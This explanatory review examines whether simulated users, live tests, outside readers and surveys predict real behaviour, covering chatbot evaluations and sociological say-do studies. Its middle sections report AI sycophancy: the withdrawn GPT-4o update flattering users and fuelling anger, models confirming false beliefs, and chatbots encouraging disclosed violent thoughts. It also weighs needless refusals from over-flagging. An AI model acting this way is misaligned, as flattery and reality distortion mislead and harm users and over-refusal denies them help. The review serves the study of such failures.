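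The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with human customers. It did better with most of the general-purpose models as customers, succeeding in up to 77.8 percent of tasks. Zhou and colleagues describe the simulations as an "easy mode". The simulated customers seldom lost their temper, and they gave their full name, email address and order number at once, while a person might mention only that they wanted to return something. Very short messages made up 29 percent of the human turns but only 1 percent of GPT-4o's.

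To compare behavior, Zhou and colleagues calculated a score for each feature, where M is the simulator's value and H is the human value:

score = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

Polite phrases appeared in 49.0 percent of GPT-4o's turns and 15.3 percent of human turns, which gives a score of about 48, where 100 means the two are equal. An overall index combines such scores with measures of how closely the simulator matches people's success rates and their ratings of the agent. The best simulator reached 76.0, while separate groups of people reached 92.7 when compared with each other. Stronger language models were not reliably better simulators. Instructing one model to act more like the human participants brought some features closer to theirs, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

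One cause is the test's design. As *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out, the simulated customer in τ-bench is told to pursue a goal and stops only once it has reached it. It can't decide that the flight is too expensive or give up in annoyance. Designers can loosen such restrictions, and some now make simulated users less forthcoming. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical model whose developers generated patients whose first message reveals minimal, partial or full information, with probabilities based on 10,965 real health conversations. The simulated patients in *PersonaChatBench* (2026) differ in their trust, patience and willingness to volunteer facts. These methods address how much people leave out, but designers still have to guess which fact a frightened person would omit.

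The best evidence for simulation comes from AI systems that interview people for research. In *InterviewPlayground*, Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026) built simulated interviewees with six traits that researchers on interviewing consider important, such as memory, talkativeness and willingness to disclose. Each interviewee has 200 invented memories. When the interviewer asks a question, the program retrieves the five most relevant memories, with random errors that imitate forgetting, and a language model writes the reply.

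Ivey and colleagues then ran 15 studies with 450 real people, using five AI interviewers and three topics: weight management, Asian American identity and the use of AI at work. Across 12 measures, including how much relevant material the interviewer obtained, the simulated and human results had an average correlation of 0.86. This is a strong result for comparing interviewers, but the simulations do not try to predict how any particular participant will respond, and they leave out hostile participants. They also depend on data from real people, because Ivey and colleagues used surveys from their human studies to set the mix of traits among simulated participants.

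Interviews may be an easier case for simulated users than medical advice or customer service because the AI asks the questions, so the person can answer without knowing what is important. If this explains the difference, simulated users should predict best, and the argument for live testing should be weakest, where the user has little influence over the direction of the conversation.

Other comparisons from 2026 are mixed. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites Seshadri and colleagues, who found that an AI agent's success rate depended on the choice of simulator, and Chen, who found that simulated customers understated the differences between real groups. It also cites a more favorable study by Kirk and colleagues, who found similar slopes for participants and for simulated copies of them. Similar slopes mean that a simulator responds to a change much as people do, even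 if it gets the average wrong.

Realistic dialogue is weak evidence that a simulator predicts anything. Experts rated Ivey and colleagues' simulated interviewees as realistic as the human ones, and in that case a comparison with real studies supported the simulation. Simulated chats with mental health chatbots often lack such a comparison, and *VERA-MH* warns that it is unclear what clinicians should compare them with. Clinicians know transcripts of talk therapy, but people usually write to chatbots much more directly.

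Zhou and colleagues suggest still using simulated users to compare many agents, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds. Their experiment shows that simulators overestimate success rates, but it provides less evidence about rankings because the people in the study talked to only one agent.

### Acted illnesses and old models

The human participants in these experiments were also pretending. Bean and colleagues paid people £2.25 to imagine an illness, and nobody was in pain or stood to lose anything by choosing the wrong care. The researchers used scenarios to protect participants and acknowledge that this left out the urgency and stress of a real emergency. Chang and colleagues likewise assigned their participants a question, and Zhou and colleagues a shopping problem, so the conversations in these studies were live but lacked the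 stakes of a real problem.

Bean and colleagues' participants worked from a neat written list of symptoms they didn't have, and it isn't obvious which way this biased the results. A real patient has more reason to read carefully and can check whether the pain gets worse on moving. But a real patient has no such list, and a frightened person might leave out even more than the participants did.

The three models are also old. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, though not necessarily with real users. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, one of them said that tests of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested how well five newer models, including GPT-5.2,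 judged the urgency of medical cases. Average accuracy rose from 63.6 to 70.1 percent when messages like those a patient might write replaced an exam format, so artificial tests can also underestimate a chatbot. That study's researchers wrote the messages themselves, so the result doesn't show what patients would leave out.

A trial in China comes closer to repeating the original study. The registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2025) describes a plan for 6,360 people to read a short medical case, guess the diagnosis, and then revise their guess using either DeepSeek or a search engine. The trial finished in July 2025, but the entry includes no results.

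Other studies have tested chatbots on people with real symptoms. In *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), 13,917 people described their own complaints to a chatbot built on Google's Gemini and offered through the Fitbit app. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five versions. One let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do, and the other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. The researchers counted a case as correct if the chatbot's top five diagnoses included the one the person had received from a clinician. The four interviewing versions were about 28 percent more accurate on average than the one that let the user lead.

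This directly supports the argument from contingency, because the version that relied on users to volunteer information did worst. It also suggests a remedy, since a chatbot that asks better questions can elicit facts that users would not have offered. Doctors who read the same conversations made less accurate diagnoses than the chatbot, but they could not question the patients, so the comparison measures how well doctors diagnose from transcripts. However, the accuracy figures describe the chatbot's list, not what users concluded from it. In Bean and colleagues' study, the larger loss occurred when users drew their own conclusions.

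Google also tested a chatbot in a clinic, in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026). The chatbot took medical histories from 98 patients while physicians watched every chat. The physicians never had to stop a chat for the safety reasons set in advance, but they stepped in to amend or supplement up to six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients were better off than with their usual care.

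A trial in Kenya had a comparison group and measured patient outcomes, although the users of the AI were clinicians. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports that 103 clinical officers treated 9,691 patients in 2025, and about half of the officers had help from a language model. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the comparison group, a difference that was not significant after statistical adjustment. The researchers concluded that the AI was safe but that any benefit was probably modest. Failures were rare in both groups, which left little room for improvement on this measure.

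## The case for outside readers as judges of harm

In the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues, people who had used GPT-4o were more willing to recommend chatbots afterward, although it had not helped them. A reader who rated those conversations poorly would have been wrong about the users' satisfaction but right about how little the chatbot helped. Cases like this are the basis for the third position in the debate, that participants' own reactions are the wrong standard for judging harm.

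### Reactions and harms

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example of a user who claims to predict the price of Bitcoin from the phases of the moon with 85 percent accuracy and wants to invest their life savings. The chatbot calls the figure impressive and suggests that the user may have found something other traders overlook. The user would probably like this reply, so a reader asked to predict the user's rating should expect a high one, but a reader asked to judge whether the reply is harmful should mark it as dangerous.

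A predicted reaction is correct if it matches what the user felt or said, whereas a judgment of harm is correct if the conversation made the user worse off, for example by costing them money or leaving them with a false belief. The user's rating at the time can't establish whether that happened. But a reader who disagrees with the user isn't necessarily right, since random ratings of transcripts would also predict satisfaction badly.

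Readers might notice more than users because nobody is flattering them and they have no stake in the answer. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) studied sycophancy, an AI's excessive agreement with or affirmation of its user, by having 24 people solve problems with two chatbots that differed in how sycophantic they were. Twelve participants said they noticed no difference between the two, and one explained that they had been too absorbed in the task.

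Other users do notice sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who gave ChatGPT deliberately flawed proposals, compared its answers with those of other chatbots, or pretended to be a second person. They were still participants, but they had begun to inspect the conversation much as an outside reader would.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

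In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added a training reward for replies that users gave a thumbs-up. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

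Before the release, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about how the model behaved with ordinary users:

| Evidence | Static or live | What OpenAI recorded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Static | Performance on prepared datasets, including chat and personality | Generally good |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version | Live | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, preferences between replies, and usage | Users seemed to like it |
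| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | Live | Impressions of experienced staff who used the model themselves | Some said it felt slightly off |

The company also ran safety evaluations, but these mostly concerned malicious users, and none of its tests before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI therefore had to decide whether a few testers' impressions justified holding back an update when the other results were favorable. It chose to launch because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". The update reached everyone on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

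For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. If the employees are right, the experts had identified the fault before the launch. OpenAI's account, in which the experts had only a vague unease, is weaker evidence that experts can foresee harm.

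Neither version favors transcripts, because the static tests missed the problem and the people who noticed it had been talking to the model. OpenAI does not mention anyone reading the conversations from the A/B test. The testers differed from the ordinary users mainly in the question they answered. They checked whether the model followed the company's published principles, while the A/B test measured whether people liked the replies and came back.

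A defender of live testing could say that OpenAI measured users' reactions too early. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that the most vocal users hated the update immediately, so participants could see the fault. A longer test with more users and a way to complain might have caught it without any outside judge. OpenAI also hasn't published how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless, so nobody can say how reliable their unease is.

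OpenAI later added static tests for sycophancy, which use a fixed set of messages that might provoke flattery. In the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 on these tests, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, a drop of about 64 percent. In early measurements on real traffic, sycophancy fell by 69 percent for free users and 75 percent for paying ones. Once the company knew what to look for, the tests predicted well how much less the new model would flatter people, but they could not measure how much harm the flattery had done.

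### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, looked for harmful patterns in real use. They call a person disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript seldom shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mainly measured "disempowerment potential", or whether a conversation could lead to one of these results.

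They took about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each one as none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales:

- Reality distortion: the AI confirms or fails to challenge false beliefs. In a severe case, it agrees that the government is plotting against the user.
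- Value judgment distortion: the user hands moral judgments to the AI, for instance by asking it to decide whether they are a good person.
- Action distortion: the user lets the AI make or carry out personal decisions, such as what to write to a partner.

To protect privacy, the study used a language model, rather than a person, as the outside reader of these conversations. The researchers compared the model's ratings with one human labeler's on 50 other conversations, for a total of 350 ratings. The two matched exactly in 74 percent of cases and were within one level in 96 percent. Agreement within one level is easy to reach on a four-level scale, because a grader that always answered "mild" would fall outside that range only when the human answered "severe".

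Anthropic estimates that severe potential was rare, occurring in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1 percent of those about software. Users usually invited the behavior by asking questions such as "what should I do" or "am I wrong", and seldom objected to the answer.

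Sharma and colleagues ran the same analysis on more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations that the grader rated as having moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average on all three scales, so using those ratings to predict dissatisfaction would have gotten the direction wrong.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. Conversations in which users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote, and then regretted it, had below-average ratings. Users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them still gave above-average ratings. Their satisfaction supports the third position less strongly than it might seem to, because the comparison is partly circular. Expressions of regret, such as "I should have listened to my own intuition", were among the signs used to identify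 a harmful action, so low ratings were to be expected. People who had adopted a false belief often showed it by thanking Claude or saying it had opened their eyes, which would go with high ratings.

The ratings are also limited because users who leave them may differ from those who don't, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. The study shows that outside judgments and users' approval can diverge in real conversations, but it doesn't establish that the outside judgments were right.

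Other researchers have studied the chat logs of people who say they were harmed. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers 391,562 messages from 19 such people, with a language model doing most of the reading. More than 80 percent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. *DelusionEval* (2026) uses logs from 18 such users to test newer chatbots, which still show the same behaviors.

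Developers can learn from these logs what to look for, but Moore and colleagues chose them because of how they ended. Without similar logs from people who came to no harm, no one can tell whether a reader who didn't know the ending could have picked out the dangerous ones.

### What outside readers may get wrong

In one of the severe examples in Sharma and colleagues' grading instructions, a user believes their husband is poisoning them, and the chatbot calls this alarming and urges the user to leave at once. A reader can see that the chatbot verified nothing, but can't tell whether the husband is poisoning the user. The same goes for the many conversations in which Claude called someone's partner abusive. The graders saw only one conversation at a time, and the user may have described the partner's violence in another chat the day before.

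Outside judges can also be paternalistic. OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT should respond to people in distress, and according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), an October 2025 update cut replies that fell short of the desired behavior by 65 to 80 percent. That figure measures how well the model followed the company's standard, not how users fared. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that some users had already complained that GPT-5 was colder than its predecessor and that they felt they had lost a friend. The experts may have been right about the danger to a minority, but a count of bad replies leaves out what other users lost. Sharma and colleagues accept that relying on someone else's judgment is not harmful in itself and that adults may choose to do it.

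This objection is stronger because severe cases are rare. Suppose that 1 in 1,300 conversations did real harm, and that a very good reader caught 90 percent of these and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of the rest. In 1.3 million conversations, the reader would catch 900 harmful ones and flag 12,990 harmless ones, so only about one warning in 15 would be correct. That may be acceptable if a warning only prompts a second look, but if it makes the chatbot refuse to talk about someone's marriage, most of the people refused would not have been harmed by the conversation.

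Readers also disagree, so the verdict may depend on who is reading. Someone also has to choose what they look for. Anthropic acknowledges that the analyses AI companies publish often address questions the companies chose themselves, and it has let three outside institutions run their own studies on Claude's usage data.

### Testing whether readers foresee harm

To show that readers foresee harm better than users, researchers would need three measurements of the same conversations: the user's rating at the time, a rating by readers who don't know what happened next, and a later record of how the user fared. It would directly support the case for outside readers if their ratings predicted the later record better than the users' ratings did. Otherwise, the fact that readers disagree with users would be no reason to trust the readers.

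In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026), eight people installed a browser extension that asked them to rate their chats, then to rate them again when a related email arrived, on average 44 hours later. Across the 71 conversations rated twice, users changed their trust rating in 40 and lowered it in 32 of those. They changed their harm rating in only 15, each time rating the chat more harmful. Only the change in trust was statistically significant, and only narrowly (p = 0.045), in a study that tested several ratings on very few people.

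One participant in that study confidently emailed colleagues about a workplace policy, relying on ChatGPT's description of it, and a colleague pointed out that the policy had been repealed. An outside reader would have missed this error too, unless they knew the policy. Outside readers have an advantage only when the transcript contains warning signs.

People can strongly regret a decision once they learn how it turned out. In *RLHS* (2025), participants consulted a chatbot about a purchase, decided whether to buy, and rated their satisfaction before and after learning more about the outcome. Average satisfaction fell from 3.74 to −0.16 among those who used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback. It did not drop significantly among those whose chatbot was trained on feedback that took some of the consequences into account. *Tailored to you* (2026), however, compared personalized chatbots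 with an ordinary one over several sessions and found no significant difference in how much users regretted what they had shared or decided.

Regret is an incomplete measure of harm. People may regret following good advice when bad luck spoils the result, and if a chatbot confirms someone's belief in a conspiracy theory, they won't regret the conversation while they still believe the theory. For such cases, researchers need to measure outcomes that don't depend on the user's opinion, such as money lost, hospital visits or whether a belief is true.

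Measured outcomes may not support outside readers' fears. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model different instructions and tested how well it kept to correct answers when a user pushed back. Accuracy was 81.9 percent for a version told to put accuracy first and 8.7 percent for the most sycophantic one. In live conversations, people found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying. But which version people used did not significantly affect how often they changed their opinions, among 200 who discussed policy questions, or the quality of the final text, among 198 who revised emails with its feedback. Neither result supports a reader's judgment that the sycophantic version is harmful, although flattery is unlikely to do much harm in a short discussion of plastic bans.

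## Do people act as they say they would? Evidence from sociology

The Swiss naturalization survey came close to matching the reasons behind real votes. Sociologists have compared what people say with what they do since the 1930s, and in several of their comparisons the two matched much less well. This work is relevant to AI because someone who reads about a chatbot and says "I would trust it" is predicting how they would act in a situation they aren't in.

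### A letter to hotels and restaurants

From 1930 to 1932, the sociologist Richard LaPiere traveled across the United States with a young Chinese couple, when prejudice against Chinese people was common and the law restricted their immigration. According to the university lecture *Attitudes and Behaviour*, they stopped at 67 hotels, auto camps and tourist homes and at 184 restaurants and cafés. Only one place, an auto camp, turned them away. LaPiere thought 72 of the restaurants and cafés treated them better than ordinary guests.

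Six months after the visits, he wrote to ask whether each establishment would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 people who answered, 118 wrote no, nine were unsure and one wrote yes. He also wrote to places the couple had never visited, and 113 of the 128 people who answered wrote no. The visits therefore don't seem to have changed the answers much.

The contrast in LaPiere (1934) is very large, but the letter and the visits were not directly comparable. The owner or manager probably answered the letter, while a desk clerk or waiter had admitted the couple. The letter asked about Chinese people in general, whereas the staff met two charming, well-dressed guests who spoke English without an accent and were usually with a white American. His presence doesn't fully explain the result, because the couple were also served 31 times without him. Because only one place refused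 them, the study can't show whether people who wrote "no" were more likely to turn guests away than those who wrote something else.

*Attitudes versus actions* (Dockery and Bedeian, 1989) argues that readers have commonly misunderstood LaPiere. He thought of an attitude as a tendency to act in a certain way, and he warned that a questionnaire may fail to measure that tendency. *Not all attitudes are created equal* (Sechrest, 2010) quotes his complaint that the attitudes researchers record are seldom more than "a verbal response to a symbolic situation".

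Later research showed that attitudes predict behaviour better when the question is about the specific behaviour. In a study by Davidson and Jaccard (1979), which *Attitudes and Behaviour* summarizes, married women gave their views on contraception, and the researchers recorded whether they used oral contraceptives over the next two years. Use correlated at 0.08 with attitudes to birth control in general and at 0.57 with attitudes to using oral contraceptives during those two years. Asking people in a survey whether they trust AI is more like asking the general question than the specific one.

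### Employers in Milwaukee

An influential modern study, *Walking the Talk?* by Pager and Quillian (2005), compared what employers said they would do with what they did. Brauer, Day and Hammond later reanalyzed its published figures in *Do Employers “Walk the Talk” After All?* The original study began with an experiment in which Pager sent pairs of men to apply for entry-level jobs with 350 employers in Milwaukee, Wisconsin. The men in each pair were of the same race and similar in age and credentials, but one of them, chosen at random, presented himself as having a criminal record. Employers called back 34 percent of the white applicants without a record and 17 percent of those with one. For Black applicants, the figures were 14 and 5 percent.

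In a later survey, the people in charge of hiring at the same firms said how likely they would be to hire a 23-year-old man named Chad, who had good references and got on well with people. Chad had served 12 months in prison for a drug felony and had been out for a month. His race matched that of the men who had applied to the firm. Of the 177 employers who completed the survey, 62 percent said they were somewhat or very likely to hire him.

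The researchers had usable data on both the real applicant and Chad for 156 employers. About 7 percent had called back the applicant with a record, both among employers who said they were likely to hire Chad and among those who said they were unlikely to. Kendall's tau-b, a correlation for ranked answers, was 0.012, so an employer's answer about Chad was almost no help in guessing what that employer had done.

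Many sociologists have cited this result as proof that surveys can't predict conduct, but it rests on only 11 callbacks. Brauer and colleagues calculated that, with so few callbacks, a strong link between answers and conduct would mean a callback rate 8 percentage points higher among the willing employers. They estimated the actual difference at zero, with a 95 percent interval from −9 to +8 points, so even a strong link remains possible. A study of this size would have had only a 22 to 66 percent chance of detecting one, depending on how the researchers grouped the answers. The probability that the more willing employers called back more often was 52 percent under the original grouping and between 76 and 81 percent under three others.

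The gap between the 62 percent of employers who were willing and the 7 percent who called is too large to be chance, but its size depends on whether "somewhat likely" counts as willing. Only 22 of the 156 employers, or 14 percent, said they were very likely to hire Chad. Counting only those answers, the survey figure is twice the callback rate instead of nearly nine times. Each real applicant with a record also competed with a matched applicant without one, while Chad had no competitors.

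The survey also never described a version of Chad without a conviction, so it can't show whether employers' answers would have reproduced the original experiment's main finding, that a criminal record cut callbacks by half or more.

### Testing a survey against conduct

Petzold and Wolbring, in *What Can We Learn From Factorial Surveys About Human Behavior?*, argue that, in a good test, the survey and the real decision differ only in whether someone states an intention or acts. Researchers can then put all the answers and actions into one equation:

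y = a + b·x + c·s + d·(x·s)

Here y is 1 if the person acts, or says they would, and 0 if not. The feature under study is x, for example 1 for a Turkish name and 0 for a German one, and s is 1 in the survey and 0 in real life. The feature changes real behavior by b and survey answers by b + d, so d is the survey's error about the feature's effect. The survey's error about how often people act when x is 0 is c. Either error can be large when the other is near zero.

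Sociologists developed the factorial survey in the 1970s to study attitudes and norms, but many now use it to predict what people do. In a review cited by Forster and Neugebauer, Treischl and Wolbring found that about 200 of 441 factorial survey experiments published between 1982 and 2018 (45 percent) aimed to approximate actual behavior. The proportion has grown since 2010.

Petzold and Wolbring ran their own test at the University of Mannheim. They invited 702 students to a survey about living together in Germany, and 280 took part. A random half of the participants later received an email plainly meant for somebody else. In it, the fictitious Hans-Albert Foundation awarded the addressee a scholarship, which he had to accept within a month. The addressee had either a German or an Arabic name, and the scholarship was worth either 897 euros a month or 100 euros a month for books. The other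 half saw a picture of the same email in the survey and rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to tell the sender about the mistake.

In the survey, 66.5 percent chose the top of the scale, but 37.9 percent of the students who received the email replied. The larger scholarship raised the reply rate by about 20 percentage points and also significantly raised the survey ratings. The name made no significant difference to either. Petzold and Wolbring conclude that such surveys can identify what influences behavior, and in which direction, but not how often people will act.

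The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The real half had only 140 students, so the scholarship's effect could be anywhere from about 3 to 38 points, too wide a range to show whether the survey got its size right. The agreement about names is even weaker evidence. The published estimates are consistent with an Arabic name changing the real reply rate by anything from a 22-point drop to a 13-point rise. The study could easily have missed ordinary discrimination in both halves, which would make them appear to agree.

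### The same employers, eight weeks apart

Forster and Neugebauer used a much larger sample. In 2022, they emailed a fictitious application to each of 3,002 German firms that had advertised apprenticeships in electronics, laboratory work, administration or media. Each application included a cover letter, a résumé and a school certificate. The applicants had German or Turkish names. Some were applying straight from the highest type of secondary school, and others had since started college and dropped out.

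Eight weeks later, the researchers asked the same firms to take a survey, without mentioning that the firms had taken part in an experiment, and 480 employers completed it. Each employer read eight profiles that closely resembled the real applications, including a shortened certificate, then saw all eight together and decided whom to invite.

A Turkish name lowered the chance of an invitation by 7 percentage points in real hiring, but by only 0.1 points in the survey. Starting college and dropping out lowered the chance by 5 points in the survey, but made no significant difference in real hiring, where the estimate was a gain of 2.8 points. The survey's errors about the two effects, the d in the equation, were about 7 and 8 points, and both were statistically significant. A researcher with only the survey would have wrongly concluded that these employers treat Turkish applicants fairly and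 mark down college dropouts.

Only 16 percent of the firms answered the survey, so the respondents may have been unusually fair-minded. They resembled the full sample in region and size, and the survey results matched the real ones no better when Forster and Neugebauer restricted the real applications to firms that had also answered the survey. This check is weak, though, because with about 480 applications a 7-point difference could be due to chance. Wulff and Villadsen (2020), whom Forster and Neugebauer cite, also found ethnic discrimination in real hiring that did not appear in a survey, in their case of an online panel.

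In both German studies, people judged a fixed document, so interaction can't have caused the mismatches. Some of the gap between judging and taking part therefore exists even without a conversation.

### Land disputes in rural China

Whiting and Ma (2020), in *Validating Vignette Designs with Real-world Data*, surveyed 1,897 rural residents in three Chinese provinces about conflicts over land rights. The survey included vignettes describing hypothetical disputes and questions about what people had done in real ones. Compared with the reports of real disputes, the vignettes overstated how often people take legal action, especially demanding steps such as petitioning the government or going to court. The estimated effects of political connections and legal knowledge on the decision to act also differed significantly between the vignettes and the real disputes.

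Unlike the German studies, this one relied on people's accounts of their behavior, which they may misremember or make sound better than it was. People who get into land disputes may also differ from those who only imagine one, for example because they own more contested land or are poorer. Part of the gap could come from these differences between people rather than from the vignettes.

### What the answers predicted

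The table compares the four studies in which researchers observed behavior directly.

| Decision | Said they would | Did | Effects of features | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse Chinese guests | 92% | 0.4% | Not tested | No test possible with one refusal |
| Hire, or call back, a man with a record | 62% | 7% | Not tested | No link found, but only 11 callbacks |
| Report a misdirected email | 66.5% | 37.9% | Right direction for the scholarship, size uncertain | Not tested |
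| Invite an apprentice | 59% | 54% | Wrong by 7 and 8 points | Not tested |

How often people said they would do something was usually far from how often they did it. People overstated their helpfulness to strangers in Mannheim, but also their hostility to guests in the 1930s. Stated and actual rates were closest in the apprenticeship study, but its survey was the least accurate about the effects of different factors. The survey also included applicants with a lower school certificate, whom employers invited less often, so the rates would be further apart for comparable applicants. A survey that predicts the overall rate correctly may therefore still be wrong about what affects it.

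The evidence is mixed on whether surveys predict the direction of effects. The Swiss survey and the misdirected email study suggest that they do, but the apprenticeship studies suggest otherwise. In earlier studies listed by Petzold and Wolbring, vignettes gave similar effects to real life for waiting at a traffic light, forwarding a lost letter and choosing flatmates, but not for keeping found property or setting up anonymous companies. There is less evidence on the size of effects, because distinguishing a 7-point effect from a 4-point one takes much larger samples than distinguishing it from zero.

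Sociologists have rarely tested whether a person's answers predict that person's behavior. The German studies can't be used to test this, because the Mannheim students either answered the question or received the email, and each firm got only one real application, so we can't tell whether it would have treated another applicant differently. Psychologists have more evidence. A meta-analysis by Armitage and Conner, which Petzold and Wolbring cite, found an average correlation of 0.47 between what people intend and what they do. Intentions account for about 22 percent of the variation in behavior, which is useful for comparing groups but leaves a lot of room for error about any one person.

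### Why people act differently

A common explanation is social desirability, the wish to give answers others will approve of. It fits the misdirected email, since most people would like to seem helpful. It fits LaPiere's hotels only if refusing Chinese guests was the respectable answer in a 1930s business letter, while politeness made it hard to turn a smiling couple away at the desk. Since the same explanation can cover both exaggerated kindness and exaggerated prejudice, it needs independent evidence of which answer people thought others wanted.

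Forster and Neugebauer tested whether employers hid their views in the survey by asking six questions that measure how far people deny bad impulses and claim good traits. The survey answers of employers who did this least were no closer to real hiring than those of the rest. But the questions measure a general habit, and an employer without it could still hide discrimination because it is illegal. The education result is harder to explain this way, because employers have little reason to hide their opinion of college dropouts. The survey still failed to predict how employers treated them.

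Inattention, which Hainmueller and colleagues suspected in the Swiss survey, doesn't explain the German results. Employers spent an average of 31 seconds on each profile. The answers of those who took longest, and of those who said they tried hard to answer surveys correctly, didn't reflect the real discrimination any better than the other employers' answers did.

A second explanation is that people give up nothing when a decision is hypothetical. The Chinese study supports this, because people overstated the expensive steps most. But replying to a misdirected email takes only a minute, and students still overstated how often they would do it. They may have overlooked that recipients must first notice the mistake and think of replying, since the survey question described the email as misdirected and mentioned the option of pointing this out. Some recipients may also never have seen the email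 because it landed in a spam folder.

Like Möller and Petzold, Petzold and Wolbring consider both norms and the sacrifice needed to follow them, because survey respondents can follow a demanding norm without making the sacrifice. That could explain why the Turkish name mattered only in real hiring. But it also implies that the survey should have correctly predicted how employers treat college dropouts, whom no strong norm protects, and it didn't. Forster and Neugebauer suggest that surveys may better predict decisions that take little effort, such as forwarding an email, than decisions about job interviews, which take up a firm's time and money. That would make time and money the main factor, but it still doesn't explain why employers were stricter about an applicant's education in the survey, where they were spending neither.

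Finally, the answer and the action may come from different people or different moments. This is a serious problem for LaPiere. It could also explain part of the German hiring results, because most survey respondents choose apprentices together with colleagues. When Forster and Neugebauer looked only at respondents who decide alone, answers matched actions no better, although there were only 79 such respondents. The Mannheim study randomly assigned students to receive the email or answer the question, so differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain a gap of almost 29 points.

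### Making the choice less hypothetical

Economists call the part of the problem that comes from the setting "hypothetical bias". In *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues define it as the deviation in some measure that arises because researchers collected choices in a hypothetical setting instead of a more realistic one. They deliberately leave the direction open. People often overstate what they would pay for a product, but in travel surveys they tend to understate what they would pay to save time.

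Researchers can study choices with varying degrees of realism. To learn which road drivers prefer, they can ask drivers online, have them pay real tolls in a driving simulator, or assign them trips in their own cars. They can also track drivers' usual trips with their knowledge, or analyze phone data without influencing them. Haghani and colleagues found 39 studies that compared hypothetical answers with choices in experiments with some real consequences, like the simulator, but only seven that used behavior observed without the person's awareness. Most of what economists know about hypothetical bias therefore comes from comparing one experiment with another.

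Haghani and colleagues review more than a dozen ways to reduce the bias. Before asking the questions, researchers can warn people that respondents tend to exaggerate, have them swear to answer honestly, remind them of their budget, give them time to think, or tell them that their answers may influence a real decision. Afterward, researchers can ask how certain each person is and count an unsure yes as a no. They conclude that these methods reduce the bias overall, though results vary somewhat, and recommend that every study use at least one.

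The sociological studies suggest that correcting for certainty can help but isn't always enough. In Milwaukee, counting only the employers who were "very likely" to hire Chad lowered the stated figure from 62 to 14 percent, much closer to the callbacks. In Mannheim, the 66.5 percent already included only students who had chosen the highest rating, and it was still far too high. The correction also works best when people exaggerate their willingness. It is less clear how it would reveal discrimination against Turkish applicants, since the employers in the survey may have been quite certain that the name made no difference to them.

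### Evidence that would settle the disagreement

An experiment could test the account based on effort and norms by varying both. Researchers could send misdirected messages that take either one click or a long form to correct, and where keeping quiet would either hurt somebody or only leave a mailing list untidy. A random half of the participants would get the real message, and the other half would read a description of it and say what they would do. If the account is right, the survey answers should be wrong about effects only where correcting the mistake is both laborious and clearly the decent thing to do. Large errors in other cases, like the one about college dropouts, would refute the account.

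To test whether errors in hiring surveys arise because employers' answers have no consequences, researchers could tell a random half of the employers, truthfully, that an agency will use their ratings to choose which real applicants to send them. If discrimination appeared only in that half, the lack of consequences would be the cause. If it appeared in neither half, the researchers would have to look at other differences between filling in a survey and working through a batch of applications.

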